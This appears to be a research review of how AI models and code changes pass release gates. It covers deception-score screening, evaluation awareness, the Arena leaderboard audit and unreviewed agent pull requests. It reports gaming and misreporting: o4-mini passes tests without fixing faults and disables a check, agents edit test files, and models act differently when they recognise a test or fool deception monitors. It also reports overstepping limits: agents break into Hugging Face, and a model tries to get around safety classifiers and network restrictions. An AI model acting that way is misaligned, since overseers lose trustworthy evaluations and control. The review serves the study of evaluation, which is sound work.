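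The choice of probes matters as much as their number. In other runs, the gate used 12 fixed probes from four of the eight categories for the first three generations, and all 24 after that. A random set of 12 would have an 11% chance of missing a program that fails one whole category, but the fixed set always misses it if that category is one of the four left out. In 72 runs of the consent task, only 15.3% of the chosen programs were still safe by the third generation.

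Starting with the full test prevented such failures in a smaller comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the editing, 14 of 24 runs used an unsafe program at some point under the gradual schedule, compared with none of 24 under the full test. The full test also gave the editing model more information about its mistakes, so some of the benefit may have come from the model correcting programs rather than from the test rejecting unsafe ones.

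Across 288 runs on four tasks, the stricter gate, which applied full testing from the start, cut running costs by an average of 43.4%, and every final program was correct. The gradual schedule cut costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were correct. For programs that ran only a little, testing cost more than the optimisation saved.

### When no candidate passes

In 25 of the 432 pools, all three candidates failed the full test. When the gate kept the current program in these pools, 14 ended with an unsafe program and 11 with one that made other mistakes, so the gate chose a safe program in 96.8% of all pools. When the gate restored the founder instead, it chose a safe and correct program in every pool.

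All 14 unsafe cases came from three runs edited by the model Qwen3 Coder, so they are not 14 independent failures. But the fallback rule made the same difference with stronger editors. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. On the first attempt, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's candidates failed in six cases, and all of Sonnet's failed in eight. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all of these 14 cases, and restoring the founder fixed all of them.

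The program known to be correct behaved correctly, as expected. But the comparison shows that rejecting an update does not make a service safe if the version already in use is faulty. A gate that only screens new versions leaves that fault in production.

Restoring an old version works only while that version is still correct. In another experiment, the researchers introduced a new kind of permission after four generations of full testing. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, although all the founders still worked. In a related experiment with archives of earlier programs, a gate that relied on old test scores chose an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive contained a correct one each time. Rerunning the tests removed all 22 failures on the updated test, but three of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe on separately written scenarios.

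Another rule change made every existing program invalid, including the founder. The only way to avoid unauthorised actions was to pause the service until the model produced a repair. The model produced one within one generation in 23 of 24 runs and within two in the other.

### Screening models by a deception score

The permission tests measured behaviour directly. Developers may also use indirect signs, such as a deception score from a classifier applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Hochberg used public results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, to examine how well such scores would work as a gate.

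That study trained language models to write code and rewarded them for passing a visible test, while withholding further tests. It also penalised high deception scores. Hochberg's main analysis covers 266 training runs of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. The runs differed in the classifier, the size of the penalty and the strength of regularisation, which keeps the trained model close to the original.

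For each run, Hochberg compared the share of programs that passed the visible test with the share that passed all tests. A gap of more than 10 percentage points means many programs passed the visible test but failed at least one other. Either cheating or ordinary mistakes can cause such a gap.

Hochberg first kept only the runs with an average deception score of 0.1 or less. This left 119 runs, of which 75 had gaps above 10 points. Training can change a model's activations in ways that make the classifier inaccurate, so Hochberg also scored the same text using the original, untrained model. Requiring both scores to be 0.1 or less left 67 runs, of which 33 still had gaps above 10 points.

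| Screen | Runs kept | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 150 (56%) | 90 (34%) |
| Score from the trained model | 119 | 75 (63%) | 47 (39%) |
| Scores from both models | 67 | 33 (49%) | 19 (28%) |

Screening by the trained model's score alone raised the share of runs with gaps above 10 points from 56% to 63%, because half of the 150 runs with these large gaps passed but only 38% of the other 116 did. Adding the original model's score reduced the share to 49%, but it also reduced the number of runs with smaller gaps that passed from 44 to 34.

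The 0.1 threshold accounts for part of this result. Hochberg chose it as an illustration, and it excluded 36 of the 54 most strongly regularised runs, although all 54 had gaps below 10 points. In a later check, Hochberg used those 54 runs to set a separate threshold for each model and classifier, then screened the other 212 runs. Before screening, 42% of the 212 had gaps above 30 points. Among the runs that passed, the share was 44% when screening used only the trained model's score and 21% when it used both scores. Under either choice of threshold, the trained model's score did not help on its own, but adding the other score did.

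Gaps above 30 points became less common as the penalty increased, falling from 72% of runs without a penalty (21 of 29) to 53%, 34% and then 14%. The deception scores from the trained and original models also diverged in runs without a penalty, so a misleadingly low score is not necessarily a response to being penalised. A model that fails every test has no gap, so a small gap does not mean that a model is good at coding. Among the 67 runs that passed both screens, the median share of programs that passed all tests was 43%, and the lowest was 0.5%.

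In other published experiments, training against a monitor taught some models to evade it and others to behave honestly.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it as a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. A held-out test with new questions can expose a developer's fitting of a model to the original test. But a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test may also do well on the new questions if they still look like a test. Exposing this behaviour requires a test the model can't tell apart from real use, such as a convincing simulation of deployment, or evidence from real use itself.

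*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured evaluation awareness by asking 12 models to tell evaluations from real use in 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Some questions were indirect, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. The paper reports results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher test-likeness score than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

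These figures show what models can do when asked directly, which may be more than they do unprompted. They also depend on the method. The model that had generated a real session accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every model tested rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Using questions chosen for a different model could lower the AUROC by up to 0.08, which is large given that the 12 models differ by only 0.13.

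Models may also recognise the layout of a benchmark rather than its purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated format from context in 5,733 prompts. With the two separated, the best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Changing a test's format might therefore keep some models from recognising it, but this result comes from open models and may not apply to the most capable ones.

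Another approach is to count how often models mention being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. Another model graded the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. It found them in at most 6.1% of any model's answers, and nearly all were weak or ambiguous.

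The models' activations held more information than their answers. Every model had a layer whose activations distinguished evaluation prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But these activations barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Benchmark questions and real chats also differ in style and subject, so the activations may partly reflect those differences.

The reported frequency depended heavily on the grading scale. Heidari and colleagues used a main scale from 0 to 3 and told the grader to choose the lower category when in doubt. On this scale, the trained versions of the Olmo models showed signs of awareness in about 2% to 6% of answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% of answers from the same models scored above zero. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a broader definition that counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being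 in a simulation. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Rates in commercial models have often been higher. Li and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs, and an Anthropic report in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of an advanced model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

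### How behaviour changes under test

Recognising a test affects whether a model passes a deployment gate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, with little effect on the models' answers. Other researchers found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. In a third experiment, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may have come from models recognising the test.

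Wording typical of an evaluation can change a model's style without consistently changing its accuracy. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with and without such wording. In one comparison, the evaluation wording made answers about 1,100 to 1,300 characters longer. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points at one reasoning setting and rose by 8 at another.

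Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes models that correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obedience, when the intended response is to refuse. A low score may then understate how safely the model would act in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that some models reasoned so elaborately about tests that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested.

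A developer's choices can help a model recognize when it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Held-out questions in the same style might not reveal the problem, even though it began with the training data.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to respect limits generally, its training may have covered very similar situations, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

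A test built after training can't have been a direct training target, although the model may still recognise it as a test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Release decisions outside the laboratory

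Zhang and colleagues knew from the start that the founder was correct, and they assumed that their tests judged each program correctly. A company choosing between two versions of a model often has no version it knows to be safe, and its staff may disagree about what counts as a failure. In the experiments, every choice followed a fixed rule, so no manager could override a rejection, shorten a test before a launch or accept a known fault because a competitor had just released a product.

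Candidates in a frozen pool can't respond to the gate, whereas teams in a company can bypass it or give up. Even in the laboratory, earlier choices affected later candidates. After six generations, editing the faulty version left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the founder left only one of the same 42 unsafe.

The proportions in these experiments also depend on how the researchers designed them. The 266 training runs cover a planned range of penalties and regularisation strengths, so the 56% with large gaps is not an estimate of how common such gaps are among models that companies consider releasing. The public collection was itself filtered, since it included only runs with a saved model available.

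Tests can also miss rare failures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any of its models on an automated audit of behaviour. When the company monitored internal use of the model, however, it found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If such an attempt occurred once in every 10,000 outputs, a test with 1,000 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Whether that rate should delay a release depends on how much damage an attempt could do and what would be lost by waiting, and no one in these experiments had to make that choice.

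## Audits of leaderboards and benchmarks

Companies have a financial stake in their positions on public leaderboards, so leaderboard records show how developers respond to a real filter. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now named Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a project at UC Berkeley. Outside researchers audited it in 2025, and its operators disputed many of the findings. The two sides argued mostly about whether the scores were distorted. There is much less evidence about whether worse models reached users as a result.

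### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model *i* a positive strength *θ*<sub>i</sub> and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

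*θ*<sub>i</sub> / (*θ*<sub>i</sub> + *θ*<sub>j</sub>).

The operators find the strengths that best fit the votes and convert each strength, *θ*, into a score of 1,000 + 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*θ*). A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%. Two models' scores can be compared even if voters never compared the models directly, as long as a chain of comparisons through other models connects them.

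Every score includes some chance error. With *n* votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so it favours no company if all scores are public. But if a company publishes only the highest of several scores, that score tends to be too high (the winner's curse), and a rival that tested only once tends to look worse, even with an equally good model.

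### The design of the audit

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records covering 2 million battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons), 243 models and 42 providers. The public records leave out battles involving unreleased models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They also simulated the effect of private testing, submitted several models of their own, and trained three models on different amounts of Arena data.

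Eight of the 13 authors worked for the AI company Cohere or its research arm. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, and some of the authors had submitted models to Arena. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of their experience as participants. Arena's operators, then called LMArena, also had an interest in defending the leaderboard.

### Who tested in private

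Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing on LMArena's main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. These counts are approximate because a model's output about its origin can be wrong. For example, some systems that LMArena was testing generated responses identifying them as ChatGPT. The study period also coincided with Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested more models at other times.

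Singh and colleagues charged that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere's total includes variants submitted for the audit, and according to the researchers, the company had tested none privately before. The audit found very uneven use of private testing, but no evidence that LMArena had refused any provider.

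The researchers also alleged that companies could choose which scores became public. LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a company can still compare its private scores and release the model that did best. The public then sees one high score and doesn't know how many attempts it took.

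### What private testing is worth

Singh and colleagues gave a model's variants true scores averaging 1,200, simulated votes, and recorded the highest score. The paper's summary box lists a gain of about 100 points from choosing among 10 variants, but the revised main text and appendix list about 50 points from 20 variants. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation.

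LMArena simulated 50 identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points from luck alone after 3,000 votes. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for this case, but its formula is an approximation that overstates the expected maximum. The exact expected maximum gives a gain of about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's result.

They disagree mainly about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, objects that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with real differences between models, and argues that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job". The winner's curse formula can separate the two effects. The table applies it to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

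| Spread of true scores (standard deviation) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical variants) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If the variants differ as much as in the last row, most of the winner's lead is real, because Arena's voters would keep preferring that variant. LMArena is right that this part of the lead is not a statistical error, but it can still make comparisons between companies misleading, since a company with a weaker set of models can outrank a stronger rival by testing more of them. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed.

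The researchers also tested their argument on the live site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference is noise because the confidence intervals, which extend about 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge that a company could keep the luckier score.

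Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their confidence intervals overlap too, but if these are 95% intervals, the 38-point difference is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Singh and colleagues submitted only two versions in each test, to limit the demand on volunteers' time, so the tests don't show what a company would gain from submitting 27.

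LMArena also argued that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. If 3,000 private votes produce a score that is 13 points too high, adding 3,000 new votes reduces the error to about 6.5 points, and adding 27,000 reduces it to 1.3. But a company announcing a new model will quote its score at launch, when the error is largest.

### Access to requests and votes

Testing more variants also gives a company more data, because it receives the requests that visitors send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. Another 41 models, all fully open-source, received 8.9%.

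LMArena objected that the paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% according to LMArena's statistics. But the paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about what to call "open". LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of the battles collected for the paper.

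To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they compared the models' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. They also checked more general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

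| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings are 98.6% correlated with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

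The flat MMLU results show that the gain did not extend to multiple-choice questions, but MMLU does not measure whether the models also became better at answering open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena. If they did, some of the gain was a real improvement. Some of it could also come from familiarity with repeated requests, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

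The audit also found that 205 of the 243 public models were receiving few or no new battles, although LMArena had officially retired only 47. This matters because the requests change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

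### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a reader of the newsletter thezvi pointed out that Meta's announcement credited the model's Arena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Users who downloaded Maverick got a different version. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a provider tested 27 variants privately before releasing one model publicly, which ranked second.

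In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, though the differences between models' scores were often marginal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version "has no tuning for that at all".

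The Arena score came from a different candidate, so the released model had bypassed the gate. More votes would have made the score more precise, but it would still have measured the other model. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account suggests that the substitution extended beyond Arena.

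The operators criticised the lack of clear disclosure and did not object to tuning a model for voters' preferences. LMArena argues that any sizeable increase in an Arena score requires a substantial improvement in the model. This is reasonable if voters reward what users need. But Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better, so a developer may be able to raise a score by changing the style of the answers.

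### Arena's policy since 2025

In its reply to the audit, LMArena planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, applies more broadly, to any model that a company tested anonymously and then released. The model's score is preliminary until it receives "enough fresh votes" after release, but the policy does not specify how many.

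The label warns readers that luck may have raised the score. It matters most for models with few votes. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is about 11 points and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

The policy also addresses the Maverick problem. A company may have a model listed shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the released version. The company must also make the model public within two weeks of receiving a score.

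Companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Willison asked for a footnote with the number of variants a company tried before choosing the winner. Without this information, a reader can't tell a company whose models all do well from one that found a single high scorer among many. New votes don't correct for choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes. Arena also shares the conversations from private tests with the company, which can learn from them.

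### Models that cheat on benchmarks

AI agents can also inflate a score without their developers' involvement. Hamin and Edelman describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, searched records of its past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, regardless of the agent's intent or whether it broke a stated rule.

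CAISI used an AI tool to search the records, and people then checked each case of successful cheating. The figures are lower bounds because the tool could have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of records with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
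| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws, internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These percentages are averages over several models, and they can hide larger effects on individual scores. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that, of the five models it examined for this, only o4-mini wrote code that passed the SWE-bench tests without properly fixing the fault, on five of 498 tasks. That is 0.2% of the five models' records, but it adds one percentage point to o4-mini's score, enough to change its rank if another model is close. In one case, o4-mini was supposed to stop an internal check from failing and instead disabled the check.

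Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and several edited test files on SWE-bench. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face.

NIST's *Background* to the study also cites larger effects that other evaluators found. When Scale AI blocked models from visiting Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more often. An agent can cheat without evaluation awareness, because looking up an existing solution is often a sensible way to do real work.

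Cheating on a test of dangerous hacking skills can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer used the result as a safety gate, the likely error would be to delay or restrict the model unnecessarily. On a test of software repair, the same kind of cheating could let a model pass when it should fail.

### Training for the tasks on the test

A developer can also fit a model to a test without seeing any of its questions, by training it only for the kinds of task the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest score. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those. The paper proves that no fixed set that omits relevant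 tasks can guarantee the best model for society.

A small example based on their simulation shows how training only for a test can lower overall skill. Suppose that eight skills matter equally, the test covers four, and the squares of a model's skill levels can add up to at most 1. A developer that treats all eight skills equally reaches about 0.35 in each, while one that trains only for the test reaches 0.50 in the four tested skills and zero in the others. Training only for the test therefore raises the average on the test from 0.35 to 0.50 but lowers the average over all eight skills from 0.35 to 0.25.

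If an evaluator picks its tasks at random and keeps them secret until after training, the developer has a reason to prepare for any task that might appear. A developer that overestimates what the evaluator knows may also prepare for tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. But a developer that expects a narrow test will still train narrowly. Repeated tests also reveal which tasks the evaluator tends to choose. Using fewer tasks in each test reveals less but makes the scores noisier.

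Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator knew of tasks that together covered only four of the eight skills. Publishing more of these tasks did not help, because the developer still neglected the other four skills. Secret random testing came close to the best possible result when the developer knew about all eight skills and practised on enough tasks.

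The simulated developers follow the theory's assumptions, so the simulation does not show how often real companies train this way. The Arena training experiment supports only part of the theory, because more Arena data greatly improved results on Arena-style tasks but lowered MMLU scores by at most about two percentage points.

### Effects on the models people use

*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that companies could inflate their scores and that several tested many variants. The researchers did not have the private scores of Meta's 27 models, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained or which model it would have released without Arena.

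The Maverick episode is direct evidence of a misleading rank, but the model that earned the high score was not the one people downloaded. The released version was not especially weak, as Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of 101 models on its own index at the time of release. Some customers may have chosen it over a better model because of its apparent second place, but none of the audits checked whether any did. The high rank did not protect the model's reputation for long, and Fortune (2026) recalled that Llama 4 "was widely panned as a dud".

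Many developers don't follow the rankings closely. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena, according to Willison, but it was the most used model that month on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from different companies. Usage also depends on price, and a few large customers can affect it, so it isn't a pure measure of quality either.

Leaderboards may have more influence inside AI companies than outside them. Singh and colleagues explain that developers often finish with several versions of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on Arena can decide which one they release. If that version is worse at tasks Arena rarely tests, everyone who uses it for those tasks is worse off. Outsiders can't measure the loss, because the company never releases the other versions.

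## Software release records and surveys: what ships without review

Many software projects keep a public record of every proposed change, including the ones they turned down, which AI companies don't do when choosing among versions of a model. Researchers use these records to study how projects review code before it becomes part of a product. Since 2025, much of this research has been about code from AI agents.

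Suppose an engineer corrects an eligibility rule in the public-assistance chatbot. The engineer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project's main branch. Colleagues can see which lines would change, comment on them, ask for revisions or approve the request. Automated checks also run on the new code. One might put 500 sample applications through the chatbot and fail if any answer is wrong. A merge then adds the change to the main branch. Some companies put merged code into production automatically, while others wait for the next release.

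A project can set an approval rule that blocks a merge until certain conditions are met, such as approval from someone other than the author and passing the required checks. The public record of a pull request usually doesn't show whether the project had such a rule, so readers can't tell from it whether an unreviewed merge bypassed one.

### External approval boards

The best-known research on approvals is older than coding agents. DORA, a research programme associated with Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how they work and how well their releases go. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 people. DORA found that organisations tended to deliver software more slowly when a senior manager or a committee outside the team had to approve changes. It found no evidence that a more formal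 external process went with a lower share of failed changes.

The proposed explanation is that delay makes releases larger. A team that has to wait for a committee releases many changes at once, so each release disturbs the running service more. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation.

Batch size can strongly affect how often releases fail. Suppose, for example, that each change has an independent 2% chance of breaking the service. If a team releases changes one at a time, 2% of its releases fail. If it releases 20 together, about 33% fail, and engineers must search 20 changes for the cause. Now suppose a committee catches half of the faults before release, which reduces the failure rate for 20-change releases to about 18%. A survey that counted failures per release would make this team look far worse than one that releases changes one at a time without a committee, even though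 it ships half as many faults per change.

A correlation between approval boards and poor results can't show that review is useless. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, and DORA itself lists extra approvals as a common response to instability. A board might also prevent a few very serious failures without noticeably reducing how often changes fail.

DORA, too, compared kinds of review, and it doesn't recommend skipping review. It advises teams to have a colleague review each change during development and to use automated tests to catch faults early. Teams also performed better when members clearly understood how to get a change approved, which suggests some of the friction came from confusion about the rules.

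### Counting changes that nobody reviewed

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. The requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on the code-sharing site GitHub, and were made to projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they want to follow. No review was recorded for 61.4% of the requests, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had some observable human participation. However, 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, rather than assessments of the code.

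The 61.4% includes pull requests that a maintainer may have read and others that may never have entered a product. Duma and colleagues could not detect when a maintainer read a change without commenting, so they classed such requests as unreviewed. They also counted pull requests rather than merges.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied 19,263 merged requests that people had opened with an agent's help. They found that 79% had no review or comment from anyone except the person who opened them and automated tools, compared with 19.8% of requests without AI in the same projects. When the agent opened the request from its own account, only 1.7% merged without a human response.

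Part of this contrast probably comes from the definition. A developer might ask an agent for a change, read the result carefully and open the request personally. Gao and colleagues would count this developer as the author, so they would not count the reading as a review. If the agent had opened the request, they would have counted a comment from the same developer as outside feedback.

Pull requests from people who had written none of the project's existing code were the least likely to get a response. Among those with AI help, 87% merged without a response, compared with 23% of those without AI. Only people with permission can merge on GitHub, so either maintainers accepted these changes silently or some of the supposed newcomers were maintainers. The second explanation is possible because Gao and colleagues did not link usernames that belonged to the same person.

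The trend may be towards more review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 public projects and found that the share of merged agent-written requests that had no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written requests stayed at about 14%.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of agents' changes merged without review varied widely by type of change. Among projects that merged some requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. They suggest that projects choose which agent changes to review according to perceived risk, much as they would under a formal fast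 route for low-risk changes.

This is plausible, because test code doesn't normally run in the product. But the same pattern could appear if the projects that use agents mostly for tests also rarely review anything. Unreviewed tests are also risky, because a test that passes when it should fail weakens the automated check for every later change.

#### Why the figures differ

The table compares the main estimates.

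| Study and sample | What the figure counts | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No recorded review | 61.4% | not measured |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds of request | No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds of request | No observable human participation | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged requests | No response from another person | 79.0% | 19.8% |
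| Agarwal and colleagues, merged requests, February 2026 | No human review, all projects pooled | about 12% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, whole period | No human review, average of project rates | 34.5% | 30.5% |

The first two rows use the same dataset and definition. The second row covers only projects for which AIDev also has human-written requests, which it includes only from projects with at least 500 stars. In the excluded projects, 74% of agent requests had no recorded review. Popular projects usually have more people available to review, so comparing all agent requests with the human ones would have mixed the effect of AI authorship with that of project size. Within the same projects, agents' requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review.

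The share of merges that go unreviewed also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a large project merges 1,000 agent requests, 50 of them without review, and four small projects merge 10 each. Two of the small projects review every request and the other two review none. Across all requests, 70 of 1,040 merges are unreviewed, or 7%. The average of the five projects' rates is 41%, and the median is 5%. The pooled figure describes the typical change, while the other two describe projects. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median project had a rate near zero in every month, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges.

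The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues sorted requests by who took part in the review and averaged the shares across projects:

| People who took part | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

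If the agent counts as the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. For catching errors, the developer's check is probably somewhere between independent review and self-review. The developer didn't write the code and may notice faults in it, but a misunderstanding in the original instructions would affect both the code and the check.

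### How closely reviewers look

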